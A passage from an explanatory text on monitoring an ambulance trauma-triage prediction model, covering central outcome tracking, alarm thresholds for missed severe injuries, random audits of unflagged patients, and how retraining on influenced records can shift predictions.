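Crews can't be expected to notice when the system gets worse. Skipr reports that a Dutch ambulance worker sees a very severely injured patient only about twice a year. If the system missed 5% of such patients, that worker would encounter a missed case about once a decade. So the service has to collect outcomes centrally, including for patients at local hospitals, and compare them with the logs.

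Suppose a service has 5,000 injured patients a month, about 100 of whom are severely injured and unflagged. At a miss rate of 4.5%, it would expect four or five misses a month. If it investigates whenever there are ten or more misses in a month, it will raise a false alarm in fewer than 2% of months. If the miss rate doubles to 9%, this rule has about a 40% chance of detecting the problem each month, so on average the warning comes after two or three months of data, plus the time coders need to score the injuries. Adding up the misses over several months would detect smaller changes.

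Reviewers could also check a random 2% of unflagged low-risk patients. With 800 such patients in every 1,000, this would add 16 reviews to the 200 for flagged patients. These checks would show, months before the injury scores arrive, whether reviewers disagree with the model more often than they used to.

Using the system also changes the patient records later used to retrain it. If reviewers send more older people to trauma centres, those patients will have more scans and more intensive care, and a model retrained on their records may predict more severe injuries in older people even if their injuries are no worse. Developers should record which decisions the system influenced and treat any retrained model or new threshold as a new version. A small change may need only a check on recent records and a short silent trial, but if a change moves many patients from flagged to unflagged, the system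 should return to supervised use.
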